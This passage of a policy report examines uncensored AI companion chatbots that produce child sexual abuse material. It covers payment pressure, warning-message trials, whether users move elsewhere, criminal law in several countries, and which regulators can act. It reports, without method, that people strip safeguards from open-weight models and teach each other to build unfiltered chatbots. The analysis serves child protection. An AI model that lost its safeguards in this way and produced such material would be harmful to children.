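Directories are an easy place to start. Lin and colleagues found services built on uncensored models by searching seven directories, and customers can presumably find them the same way. A directory could require each chatbot service to explain how it prevents sexual content about children, and remove any that don't answer. Restricting paid advertising would probably achieve less against small services, because their operators can also find customers by commenting on Reddit, as the London developer did.

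Payment companies have more influence because most commercial services need to accept cards. In 2025, pressure from payment processors led one large model-sharing platform to ban models that imitate real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the platform gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Users organised to save them and uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face.

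The payment companies got the first platform to change its policy, which years of complaints might not have done, but they did not eliminate the models. Giving notice also made the models easier to copy. Notice may be fair to people whose uploads are lawful, but a host that finds a model built to produce CSAM should remove it immediately and preserve the evidence for investigators.

Financial companies can also help to trace offenders. Three financial institutions joined Lantern in 2025 after a pilot, and Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* (2025) says the programme is now open to eligible institutions in the United States. A bank might recognise payments for abuse material that look innocent to the website receiving them. Payment records are more useful against people who sell CSAM than against someone with an ordinary chatbot subscription, because the records do not show what the customer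 writes.

### The cost to lawful adult services

Payment bans are imprecise because a card company can see that a business sells sexual role-play but can't easily tell whether the characters are adults. Its safest choice may be to refuse the entire category. Adults would lose access to lawful fiction, and writers and developers who had done nothing wrong would lose income.

A blanket ban could also weaken protection for children. If services lose their card payments whether or not they filter their chats, operators have less reason to filter. Payment companies and app stores could instead set conditions, such as effective age checks, filters on both prompts and replies, and a working system for reporting CSAM. They could have an outside auditor check that a service meets these conditions and, except in urgent cases, let the service appeal before they cut it off. This would cost more than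 a ban, but it would give operators a reason to improve.

### Warnings that point to help

A service can also try to deter users from seeking abusive material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced new warnings in ChatGPT in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the warnings interrupt people who try to find such material, explain the consequences and direct them to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

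This is more gradual than the policy OpenAI described in 2025, under which it immediately banned and reported anyone who tried to generate or upload CSAM. The new warnings are for attempts to find material, so the stricter rule may still apply to more serious cases. Removing a role-play conversation could be an effective part of the penalty, because the user loses a story that may have taken weeks to develop.

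Researchers have tested warnings in other settings. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues created a fake website that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman (*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 2022). Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues studied a warning and a simple scripted chatbot on Pornhub in the UK (*reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, 2024). Umbach, Hunt and colleagues studied a change to Google's existing warning (*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, 2026). Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues compared different messages on a dark-web search engine (*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, 2026).

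| Setting | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake website | 528 men aged 18 to 32, assigned at random to a warning or none | 60% tried to enter without a warning, 43% after a text warning and 38% after one with an animation |
| Pornhub in the UK | 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, and no data from before warnings began | Almost 82% of these sessions had only one warning |
| Google Search | About 1.07 million sessions, comparing countries with and without the change | Repeat searches fell by 3.8 percentage points |
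| Dark-web search engine | 3.1 million warnings over 140 days, with messages assigned at random on seven of them | Clicks on help links rose from 8.7% to 15.7% of warnings, with no detectable fall in banned searches |

The fake website provides the clearest evidence that warnings deter people because the researchers chose at random which visitors saw one. CrimeSolutions, a US government guide to research on crime prevention, rates online warnings as "effective" based on more than one study. But the researchers could not ethically offer real CSAM, and some men who left an unfamiliar website might have stayed on one they knew.

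The 82% from Pornhub is much weaker evidence, because many people might have made only one such search even without a warning. Comparing periods with the chatbot on and off gives better evidence. Warnings followed 0.101% of searches in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, and 0.080% a year later, when it was running. The rate rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was off. This suggests the chatbot had some effect, but most of the earlier fall persisted without it, and changes to the warning's wording in 2023 complicate the comparison.

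Google's result measures the benefit of improving an existing warning, not of introducing one. The old warning focused on reporting illegal material, while the new one emphasised the consequences of searching for it and linked to therapeutic services. Umbach and colleagues compared nine countries that received the new warning with five that had no such warning at any point in the study. The reduction had a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.0 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study followed people only within a single search session, and several of its researchers worked for Google.

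Few people who see a warning go on to seek help, except on the dark web. About 0.73% of sessions in Google's study included a click on a help link. On Pornhub, 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 490 recorded visits to a support website and about 68 calls or chats with its helpline. The rate was much higher on the dark-web search engine, perhaps because its users were more concerned about their behaviour or because the site showed them help links instead of search results. That rate counts clicks rather than people, and a click does not show that someone completed a programme.

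Wording and layout both affected click rates there. A neutral message in the new layout was clicked 12.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the old page. The most effective message, which stressed the harm to children, was clicked about a fifth of the time. Ó Ciardha and colleagues found no clear evidence that any message reduced banned searches, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall or a small rise.

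*Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, the Finnish charity that worked on the trial, includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for CSAM. Three quarters of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The figure combines two very different outcomes, and a survey cannot confirm either. Most of this research comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers. Joel Scanlan worked on all four studies in the table, and he and Caoilte Ó Ciardha advised OpenAI.

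None of these trials tested a warning in the middle of a role-play with a chatbot. A user absorbed in the story might ignore the warning, or it might be especially effective because it interrupts the fiction. A companion service could easily test this by showing users different messages at random and counting how often they returned to the same subject.

Warnings also do less damage than bans when a filter makes a mistake. Google's system sometimes warns people who are looking for news about abuse cases. The dark-web search engine blocks even general sexual terms because such searches there are strongly associated with CSAM, but the same rule would block legitimate use on a site for lawful adult role-play. An innocent user can dismiss a warning in seconds, but a 24-hour pause is more serious, particularly for someone who depends on the chatbot for work. A service that uses pauses therefore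 needs a more accurate filter and a quick way to appeal.

### Do people simply go elsewhere?

The main objection to all these measures is that they move abuse instead of preventing it. Cristina López G, who co-wrote Graphika's report on harmful characters, told the Bureau, "You don't eliminate demand". She said some users were forming communities to teach each other how to build chatbots without safeguards.

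OpenAI's bans on erotic chatbot companies in 2023, Character.AI's exclusion of teenagers and the removal of the 5,000 models all sent some people elsewhere, but the people who moved are easier to see than those who gave up. The number of copied models does not measure how many people continued to use them.

The warning trials suggest that some people give up. On the fake website, a warning of a few sentences reduced attempted entry by more than a quarter. Running a model at home takes much more effort than dismissing a message, and the user loses the ready-made characters and the convenience of a phone app. These obstacles probably deter curious people more than those with a strong and lasting interest, some of whom will learn to run a model themselves.

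But the trials did not establish where people went afterwards. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that Pornhub users might have moved to other websites or the dark web. Blocked searches on the dark-web search engine fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while its total searches doubled. Its warnings may have persuaded people to stop, or they may have learned that it blocked these searches and used a different site.

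Whether a closure reduces harm depends on how many users move elsewhere and what they do there. Suppose 1,000 people use a service to role-play child abuse, and 600 of them continue elsewhere after it closes. Total harm falls unless those 600 become, on average, at least two thirds more harmful than before. That could happen if they moved to a forum where people trade real abuse images, but it is less likely if they moved to a similar chatbot. Nobody has good estimates of how many users of uncensored services move after a closure, or of how much harm they do afterward.

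The objection is strongest against closing a service that already filters and reports abuse, because its users might move to one that does neither. It is much weaker when the service has no filter and earns money from sexual role-play about children, since closing it removes an easy source of that material and loses little detection. A payment company also does not need to prove that the service's users will find no alternative before refusing a share of the proceeds.

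## What does criminal law say about text, images and models?

A payment company can drop a chatbot service for almost any reason, but a court can convict someone only if the conduct fits a specific offence. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have similar rules about sexual pictures of real children. Their rules differ on pictures of invented children, and even more on text.

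### Images of real children

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech, including most pornography. The Supreme Court made an exception for sexual pictures of real children in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), because producing and circulating them harms those children. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that such a picture can be illegal even if it has serious artistic or news value. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also allowed states to punish people for keeping these pictures at home.

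Federal law also covers a picture altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act. Pfefferkorn argues that the Constitution protects neither these pictures nor pictures generated by a model whose training data included images of real abuse. Her argument about training data could apply to many pictures of invented children, because early versions of one popular image generator were trained on a dataset with links to CSAM. A prosecutor would have to prove what the model was trained on, which is difficult if the developer kept poor records.

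Many states have their own laws. North Carolina's rules on altered pictures apply if a real child is recognisable, and the prosecutor doesn't need to prove the child's name. The UNC School of Government warns that without a name it may still be hard to prove that the person exists and was under 18.

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made images that look like photographs. A 2011 EU directive sets minimum rules that each member state has to put into its own law. Member states must punish the production, distribution and possession of material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexual conduct. A companion app that turned a photograph of a schoolgirl into a sexually explicit picture would therefore produce illegal material in both the UK and the EU.

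### Images of invented children

In 1996 the US Congress banned sexual images that "appear to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images of children who do not exist. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that such images might encourage abuse, help offenders groom children, sustain the market for real abuse images and make real cases harder to prove. The Court held that none of these reasons justified banning material made without harming a child. It did not need to decide whether the images lead some people to offend, because a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to remove constitutional protection.

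An image of an invented child can still be illegal if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex
- it shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way
- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

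CSAM law protects the children in the pictures, while obscenity law rests on the idea that some sexual material has no value that would justify legal protection. Whether an image is obscene therefore does not depend on whether the child is real.

Congress used both approaches in the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Act replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" in the definition of child pornography, though Pfefferkorn finds the new wording hard to tell apart from the wording the Court had rejected. It also created an offence, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, for obscene visual depictions of minors, and specified that the minor need not exist. If the Court struck down the new definition too, prosecutors could still rely on the obscenity offence.

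Prosecutors seldom used section 1466A at first. Pfefferkorn counted 7,475 court decisions citing the main CSAM statute by December 2023 but only 138 citing section 1466A, possibly because obscenity is harder to prove. The section also covers drawings. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to review their client's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon that showed no real person (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

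Under British law, a picture that looks like a photograph of a child is a pseudo-photograph whether or not the child exists. A 2009 law also makes it an offence to possess a drawing or other non-photographic image of a child if it is pornographic and grossly offensive and shows certain sexual content. England and Wales introduced further offences in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), these cover possessing or sharing certain pornographic images that depict simulated incest or sexualised minors, among other things.

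The EU's 2011 directive covers "realistic images" of children, but lets member states exempt some images that a person makes and keeps for private use. The exemption does not apply if the person used real abuse material to make them, which could matter for models trained on such material. National laws also differ on unrealistic images. In Germany, creating a cartoon of child abuse is not an offence if the person does not intend to disseminate it, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026).

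The European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive in February 2024, partly to deal with AI-generated material. National governments agreed their position that December and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2025, but the two sides still had to negotiate a final text. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still relied on the 2011 directive in January 2026, and the IWF was still urging the EU to act after the first half of that year. Once the EU adopts a new directive, member states will need time to change their own laws.

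### The Anderegg ruling

The leading American case on AI-generated images concerns Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors say that he used an openly released image generator on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Instagram's owner reported him to the CyberTipline. When the Justice Department announced the charges, the deputy attorney general said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". But prosecutors charged him under obscenity law, which does not require them to prove that any child was real.

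Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to someone under 16. He challenged the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may keep obscene material in their homes. The Court later denied that protection to pictures of real children in *Osborne*, but the government conceded that it could not link Anderegg's images to a real child.

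The trial court dismissed the possession charge in February 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025) reports in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that the government repeated several arguments that had failed in 2002. It also argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the images were on a foreign-made laptop and so fell under Congress's power over trade. The judge replied that this reasoning would leave nothing of *Stanley*, since almost everyone's computer contains foreign parts.

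The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) upheld the dismissal on 25 August. The three judges had "some concerns" about applying decisions that predate modern image generators, but said that only the Supreme Court could change those decisions. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reported that one judge wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for more guidance.

This ruling applies only to obscene images of invented children that someone keeps privately at home. It does not make AI-generated abuse images legal in general, and the other three charges remain. The trial court refused to extend *Stanley* to production, so a person could go to prison for making an image at home that he has a constitutional right to keep there. The distinction is odd, but it lets prosecutors charge people who generate such images themselves. It is less useful when they can prove that someone had a file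 but not that he made or shared it.

The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. North Carolina, which is outside that area, made possession of obscene images of invented minors a felony in 2024. Defendants there can make the same argument from *Stanley*, which applies nationwide, so the UNC School of Government advises prosecutors to bring a different charge if they can show the child is real.

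The government normally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear a case. In this case that period ended on 23 November 2026, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. On 10 November Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling on the justices to clarify the law. The Seventh Circuit's decision stands unless that court reconsiders it or the Supreme Court overturns it.

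### Text with no image

The American definition of child pornography and section 1466A both cover only visual depictions, so neither applies to a chatbot that produces only text. Section 1466A has this limit because Congress wrote it to replace earlier restrictions on images after the Supreme Court struck them down.

Older obscenity laws cover text. In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court confirmed that a book without pictures can be obscene. Federal statutes prohibit mailing obscene material, importing or transporting it (including over the internet), producing it for sale, selling it as a business, and knowingly transferring it to a child under 16. They do not prohibit simply having obscene text at home.

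Prosecutors have used obscenity laws against writing about child abuse. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for sending and receiving obscene emails that described the abuse of children, and for receiving obscene cartoons. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), another appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a man who charged people to read stories about child sexual abuse on his website. Arthur's website is the closer comparison to a companion service because both make money from written material.

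In England and Wales, the Obscene Publications Act 1959 makes it an offence to publish material, including text, that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The Court of Appeal held in 2012 that sending obscene text to one person in a private online chat can count as publishing it. A separate law prohibits sending obscene messages over a public communications network. Neither law makes it an offence to keep an obscene story for one's own use.

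Keeping written advice on how to sexually abuse children is already an offence there, so a role-play that included practical guidance on gaining access to a child might be illegal even if a purely sexual scene was not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the offence to advice on creating abuse images and adds a similar offence in Scotland, with a maximum sentence of three years. In August 2026, official copies of the Act still marked these changes as not in force.

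The EU's 2011 directive does not require countries to ban written sexual stories about children, so the law varies by country. Germany punishes people who distribute such writing to the public. Possession is an offence there only if the material depicts actual or realistic events, and the country's highest criminal court held in 2013 that a description in words does not qualify. The European Commission's proposed new directive would also cover guidance, in any form, on how to commit abuse, but not ordinary fiction.

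Canada's Criminal Code goes much further, covering writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. Making, distributing and possessing such writing are offences, although the law provides a defence for legitimate purposes such as art, education and medicine. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada also made an exception for written material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use.

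The Canadian definition can cover serious fiction. In 2020, a Quebec court acquitted a horror novelist whom prosecutors had charged over a passage about child abuse, and held part of the law unconstitutional. A companion service would have difficulty using this case as a defence, because sexual description is often the main purpose of its chats.

Australian federal law covers descriptions of a person who is, or is implied to be, under 18 in sexual activity, if reasonable people would find the description offensive in all the circumstances. Using the internet to access, request or send such material can lead to up to 15 years in prison. The words "implied to be" make it harder for a service to avoid the law by leaving out a character's age. In 2008 a court in New South Wales held that cartoon characters can count as "persons" in this area of law, so it probably also covers invented children.

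### Models made to produce abuse images

The UK has the most specific law on models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term means a "thing" made or adapted for use in creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a digital file or an online service, so the offence covers both downloadable add-ons and websites.

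A general-purpose image model would not become illegal simply because someone could misuse it, but a small add-on trained on pictures of a known victim clearly would be illegal. The law is less clear on models adapted to draw adult pornography that also produce abuse images easily, and courts will need to decide what the maker adapted them to do. The offence does not cover an uncensored language model used only for text, but it might cover one adapted to write prompts for abuse images, because the Act also covers tools that facilitate the creation of images.

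Someone who received such a tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People charged with having or supplying one also have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. A model host does not commit the offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it once it knows. A host that ignored a credible report would be in a much weaker position.

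The offence is slightly narrower in Scotland, where it covers only tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it also covers tools for making certain drawings.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but its image-generator offence did not start then. Some parts of the Act, including the provision for authorised testing, started two months later. Ministers decide when the offence starts in England and Wales, and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities decide for their own versions. In August, the official text still marked all three versions as not in force. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), police guidance published in October, concerns a different offence covering "nudification" tools.

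The United States has no close federal equivalent to the laws described above. A person who trains a model on real abuse images commits an offence by possessing those images, but someone who later downloads the model may never possess them. Pfefferkorn recommended in 2024 that Congress write a narrow law against models trained on real abuse images. Such a law would fit *Ferber* better than a ban on every model that can generate an image of an invented child, because it would target products of real abuse.

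The EU's 2011 directive has no offence aimed specifically at AI models made for child sexual abuse crimes. In the negotiations on its replacement, the European Parliament wants to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted mainly for this purpose. Until that becomes law, prosecutors have to rely on national offences and general rules about helping someone else commit a crime.

### When is the company that supplied the model guilty?

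In January 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined how these general rules would apply in Germany. Computer scientists described hypothetical situations in which someone uses a model to create realistic CSAM. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the situations independently, then resolved their disagreements. Their conclusions are informed legal opinion, and a court might disagree.

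The user who deliberately generates an image is the main offender. The person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted with intent. In German law, intent includes "conditional intent", where someone recognises that a crime is possible and accepts that it may happen, but it does not include carelessness. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, so prosecutors would charge the individual legally responsible for the company.

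| Feature of the model or service | Effect on the provider's position in Germany |
|---|---|
| Someone else modified the model | Responsibility shifts mainly to the last person who modified it |
| Users download the model | The provider needs up-to-date safeguards at the time of download |
| Users reach the model over the internet | The provider needs up-to-date safeguards at each request, and is more likely to learn of abuse |
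| The terms of use prohibit CSAM | This gives no protection, and may show that the provider foresaw the risk |
| The service stores what users generate | The provider is not liable for storage until it knows of illegal content, and must then act without delay |
| The provider sells users' requests and images | It could be a main offender if it knows that they include CSAM |

Under this analysis, a developer that releases an open-weight model with good safeguards is unlikely to be guilty if someone else removes them. The person who removed them faces a greater risk of conviction, particularly if they advertised the model for sexual images. A prosecutor would still need to prove that this person accepted the risk of child abuse images, and could not do so merely by showing an interest in adult pornography.

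The study's treatment of terms of use seems too harsh. A ban on CSAM shows that the provider thought about the danger, but it may equally show that the provider did not accept that danger. The ban would be better evidence of guilt if the provider knew that users were ignoring it and did nothing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also suggest that technical experts may find it harder to claim they trusted that nobody would misuse their model. This could discourage experts from publishing models, while a less informed hobbyist might have a better defence.

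The researchers recommend running models as online services instead of releasing them for download. This is sound advice for reducing misuse, but the operator of a hosted service can more easily learn about abuse, which increases its legal risk if it then does nothing. German law can also apply to providers abroad, although a foreign hobbyist may be hard to identify or extradite.

The study deals only with realistic images. Its reasoning does not automatically extend to text, because an operator can be guilty of aiding a crime only if the user commits one. If private written role-play is lawful for a German user, the operator generally cannot be guilty of aiding it.

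The UK's new offence of online facilitation applies more directly to operators. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, people who provide, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation can face ten years in prison. This offence, too, was not yet in force in August 2026. An operator who only failed to install a filter would probably lack that intention. An operator who promoted characters for child abuse role-play might have it, if the Act's list of offences covers that role-play.

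British companies can also be guilty of offences. Forbes Solicitors' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that prosecutors can charge a company with any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. This rule took effect on 29 June 2026. In a business run by one or two people, the owners are likely to be the senior managers, so the company could be convicted alongside them.

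In the United States, a person is guilty of aiding a federal crime only if they intend to help it succeed. A seller of obscene material is guilty only if they know the nature of what they sell, though they need not know that a court would call it obscene. A developer several steps removed from a chat would rarely know anything about it, but an operator who reads its customers' conversations, as the one in Paris does, could not easily claim ignorance.

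### One role-play under five legal systems

The text cases described above all concern writing by people. No widely reported prosecution appears to rest on chatbot text alone, so it is unclear how courts would treat a scene that a user writes with a model. They might regard the user as its author, the operator as its publisher, or both.

Suppose an adult pays a companion service for a sexual role-play with an invented character who is 12. The service runs an uncensored model on its own servers. The chat contains no pictures or practical advice. A customer-support tool flagged the conversation, and the operator saw it but let it continue.

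| Where both are based | The user | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May commit an offence by receiving obscene text over the internet, but not by keeping it at home | May commit an offence by selling obscene text |
| England and Wales | Commits no offence by keeping the chat, but might by sending obscene messages | May commit an offence by publishing obscene text to the user |
| Germany | Probably commits no offence | Probably commits no offence while the chat stays private |
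| Canada | Probably commits an offence by making and possessing the text | May commit an offence by making or distributing it |
| Australia | Probably commits an offence by requesting and accessing the text | May commit an offence by supplying it |

In the American and English cases, a jury could also find that the chat is not obscene. The operator's knowledge matters in most of these countries. In England, for example, publishers have a defence if they have not examined the material and have no reasonable cause to suspect it is obscene. This operator has lost that defence, but one who never looked might still have it, which gives services some incentive not to check their chats.

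If the same user ran the model at home, the American charge of receiving obscene text would mostly not apply, because nothing would arrive over the internet. A Canadian user could argue that he had created the text alone for his own use, as *Sharpe* allows, but a prosecutor could answer that a model wrote half of it. An Australian user might avoid the federal offence of using the internet to obtain the text, but state laws also prohibit possession. In New South Wales, for example, the definition of prohibited material includes written descriptions.

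Publishing the chat would make the largest legal difference in Germany, where it is an offence to make sexual writing about children available to the public. If the user posted the scene in the service's gallery, he would probably be committing a crime under German law for the first time. The operator could be guilty of aiding him if it knew about the scene and left it online.

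## Which regulators can act, and which services fall outside their rules?

An online safety regulator can require a service to reduce the risk of abuse before it happens, and fine it for failing to do so, whereas a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person did and, usually, what they intended. But regulators can act only against the kinds of service their legislation covers, and legislatures wrote many of the definitions with social media and search engines in mind.

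### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps to reduce it. These duties have applied since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026). Whether they apply to a chatbot service depends on what else the service lets people do.

| What the service does | How the Act treats it | Main duties |
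|---|---|---|
| Lets users share characters, chats or pictures with each other | User-to-user service | Reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children |
| Searches several websites or databases for its answers | Search service | Similar duties for search results |
| Publishes its own pornographic pictures or videos, without sharing or search | Pornography provider | Effective age checks |
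| Writes text in private chats, using only its own model | Not covered | None |

*Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that a chatbot is outside the Act if it fits none of the first three rows. Erotic writing does not put a chatbot in the third row, because the Act's rules for pornography providers exclude content that consists only of text. An uncensored service that offers private, text-only role-play therefore has no duties under the Act, even if it writes sexual scenes about children. If the service starts producing pornographic pictures, it has to keep children out but still does not have to assess the risk that it will produce CSAM.

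A small difference in features can decide whether a service is covered. Ofcom says a site becomes a user-to-user service if people can share what its chatbot generates with other users, for example in a group chat. Two companies could therefore run the same model with the same characters, and only the one that lets users share the output would have to deal with illegal content.

In early 2026, Ofcom investigated the social network X over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom could only consider whether that service had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

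The Act may also leave a gap within the services it covers. For user-to-user services, it defines illegal content as content that comes from users. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether this includes replies from a chatbot controlled by the provider. If it doesn't, a companion service might have to remove an abusive character from its gallery but have no duty concerning what that character writes in private chats.

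### What the UK government proposes

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close the gap through regulations. The power took effect when the Act became law in April. It applies to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate content with AI, even if only in part of the service. Ministers can give these services the same duties on illegal content as social media companies and require them to report child sexual exploitation. The regulations can also cover content that did not come from a user, which would settle Taylor Wessing's question.

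On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Both Houses must approve them. According to a Reuters report, *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government is asking only how to close the gap.

Services that break the new rules could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum would be £18 million for a company with revenue below £180 million. No small operator could pay that, so Ofcom would have to set a much lower fine for it to be realistic.

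The power sets no minimum size for a service, so the regulations could cover a one-person business. But ministers may exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* justifies this as a way to keep the rules targeted and proportionate. A threshold based only on the number of users would be a poor choice for child abuse content, because a service with a few hundred customers can run an uncensored model as easily as one with millions. Ministers could simplify the paperwork for small businesses and still require them to filter.

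Developers that only publish open-weight models appear to be outside the definition and so would have no duties, because a file of weights is not an internet service. A developer would be covered if it also ran the model on a public website. By the same reasoning, a model host's download pages are outside the definition, but apps that people can run on the host's site are not. The host may already be a user-to-user service, because people upload models for others to download. Once the offence of supplying a model made to generate abuse images takes effect, such a model could count as illegal content that the host has to deal with.

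Inference providers fit the Act's wording because they generate content over the internet. However, *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) describes the proposal as covering "user-facing" services, which might exclude a provider that sells only to other businesses. That would be a significant omission because one inference provider can supply many apps and read the messages from all of them.

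### Ofcom's investigation and its new codes

Ofcom can already investigate some companion services, and began investigating one in January 2026. It is examining the service's age checks and whether the company assessed if children can use it. The sections of the Act that Ofcom cites apply to user-to-user services, so the Act seems to cover this one. The service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL. The case was still open in June 2026. It does not concern CSAM, and even a large fine would not establish what a service must do about adults who role-play child abuse.

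In November 2026 the government put changes to Ofcom's codes of practice before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) lists the main ones. Under these changes, relevant services should use software to detect previously unidentified abuse images, and hash matching to find known ones, including on pornography sites where users share content. They should also ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

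The change refers to people who "generate" such content, so it is relevant to companion services that create pictures. But the detection measures cover only images, and the codes apply only to services already within the Act. The government's announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), describes new laws that "force" pornography sites to use technology. "Force" is slightly too strong, because a service may meet its legal duties in ways not set out in a code. Parliament has 40 days to object to the changes, so they are unlikely to apply before early 2027.

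Since 7 April 2026, user-to-user services have also had to report to the National Crime Agency any child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect, unless someone has already reported it, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act* notes that only certain user-to-user services have this duty. The duty does not cover standalone chatbots unless the new regulations extend it to them.

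Some of the people who shaped the Act think Ofcom is too cautious. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript of a House of Lords hearing, the former minister Jeremy Wright said the Act allows Ofcom to do more than it is prepared to do. Another former minister, Damian Collins, objected to Ofcom's view that platforms have no general duty to scan for illegal content. If Ofcom reads the new regulations this narrowly, extending the Act to chatbots may achieve less than ministers expect.

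### Australia covers text and model hosts

An industry standard under Australia's Online Safety Act has applied to generative AI services since December 2024. It covers services that carry a significant risk of generating the most serious prohibited material, including child sexual exploitation material. The Australian definition of that material includes text, so a standalone role-play service is not exempt just because it produces no images. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million (about US$32 million).

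The standard also covers model hosts, which must have terms against misuse and enforce them. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. The new terms require people who upload models to take steps to reduce the risk that others will use them to make child sexual exploitation material. If Hugging Face does not enforce these terms, eSafety can take action against it. eSafety also said that a company behind several "nudify" services had withdrawn them from Australia after a formal warning.

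eSafety used a different power in October 2025, when it sent notices to four companion services asking about their safeguards. A company that refused to answer could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The answers revealed the missing filters and moderators described earlier. This power only compels companies to answer, so eSafety has to use the industry standard or codes to make them fix the gaps they admitted.

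Further codes took effect on 9 March 2026. They require companion chatbots that can produce sexual content to keep it away from children, which generally means checking ages with more than a tick-box. Together with the standard, these codes address both child users and adults who role-play child abuse, so Australia has the most complete rules of the four jurisdictions compared here. However, the rules are recent, and eSafety's public successes so far concern image tools more than chat.

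### What US law requires of a chatbot service

American companies must report CSAM to the CyberTipline, but they do not have to look for it. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first failure, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. The reporting law covers CSAM offences but not the separate offence for obscene images of invented minors. Companies also do not have to report text-only role-play about an invented child, although they must report an attempt to entice a real one.

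Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A girl whose face appears in such an image on a public character page could request its removal, but when the child is invented, there is nobody to make the request.

#### Does Section 230 protect generated text?

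Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. It is the main reason Americans can rarely sue a forum over another user's post. It does not block federal criminal charges.

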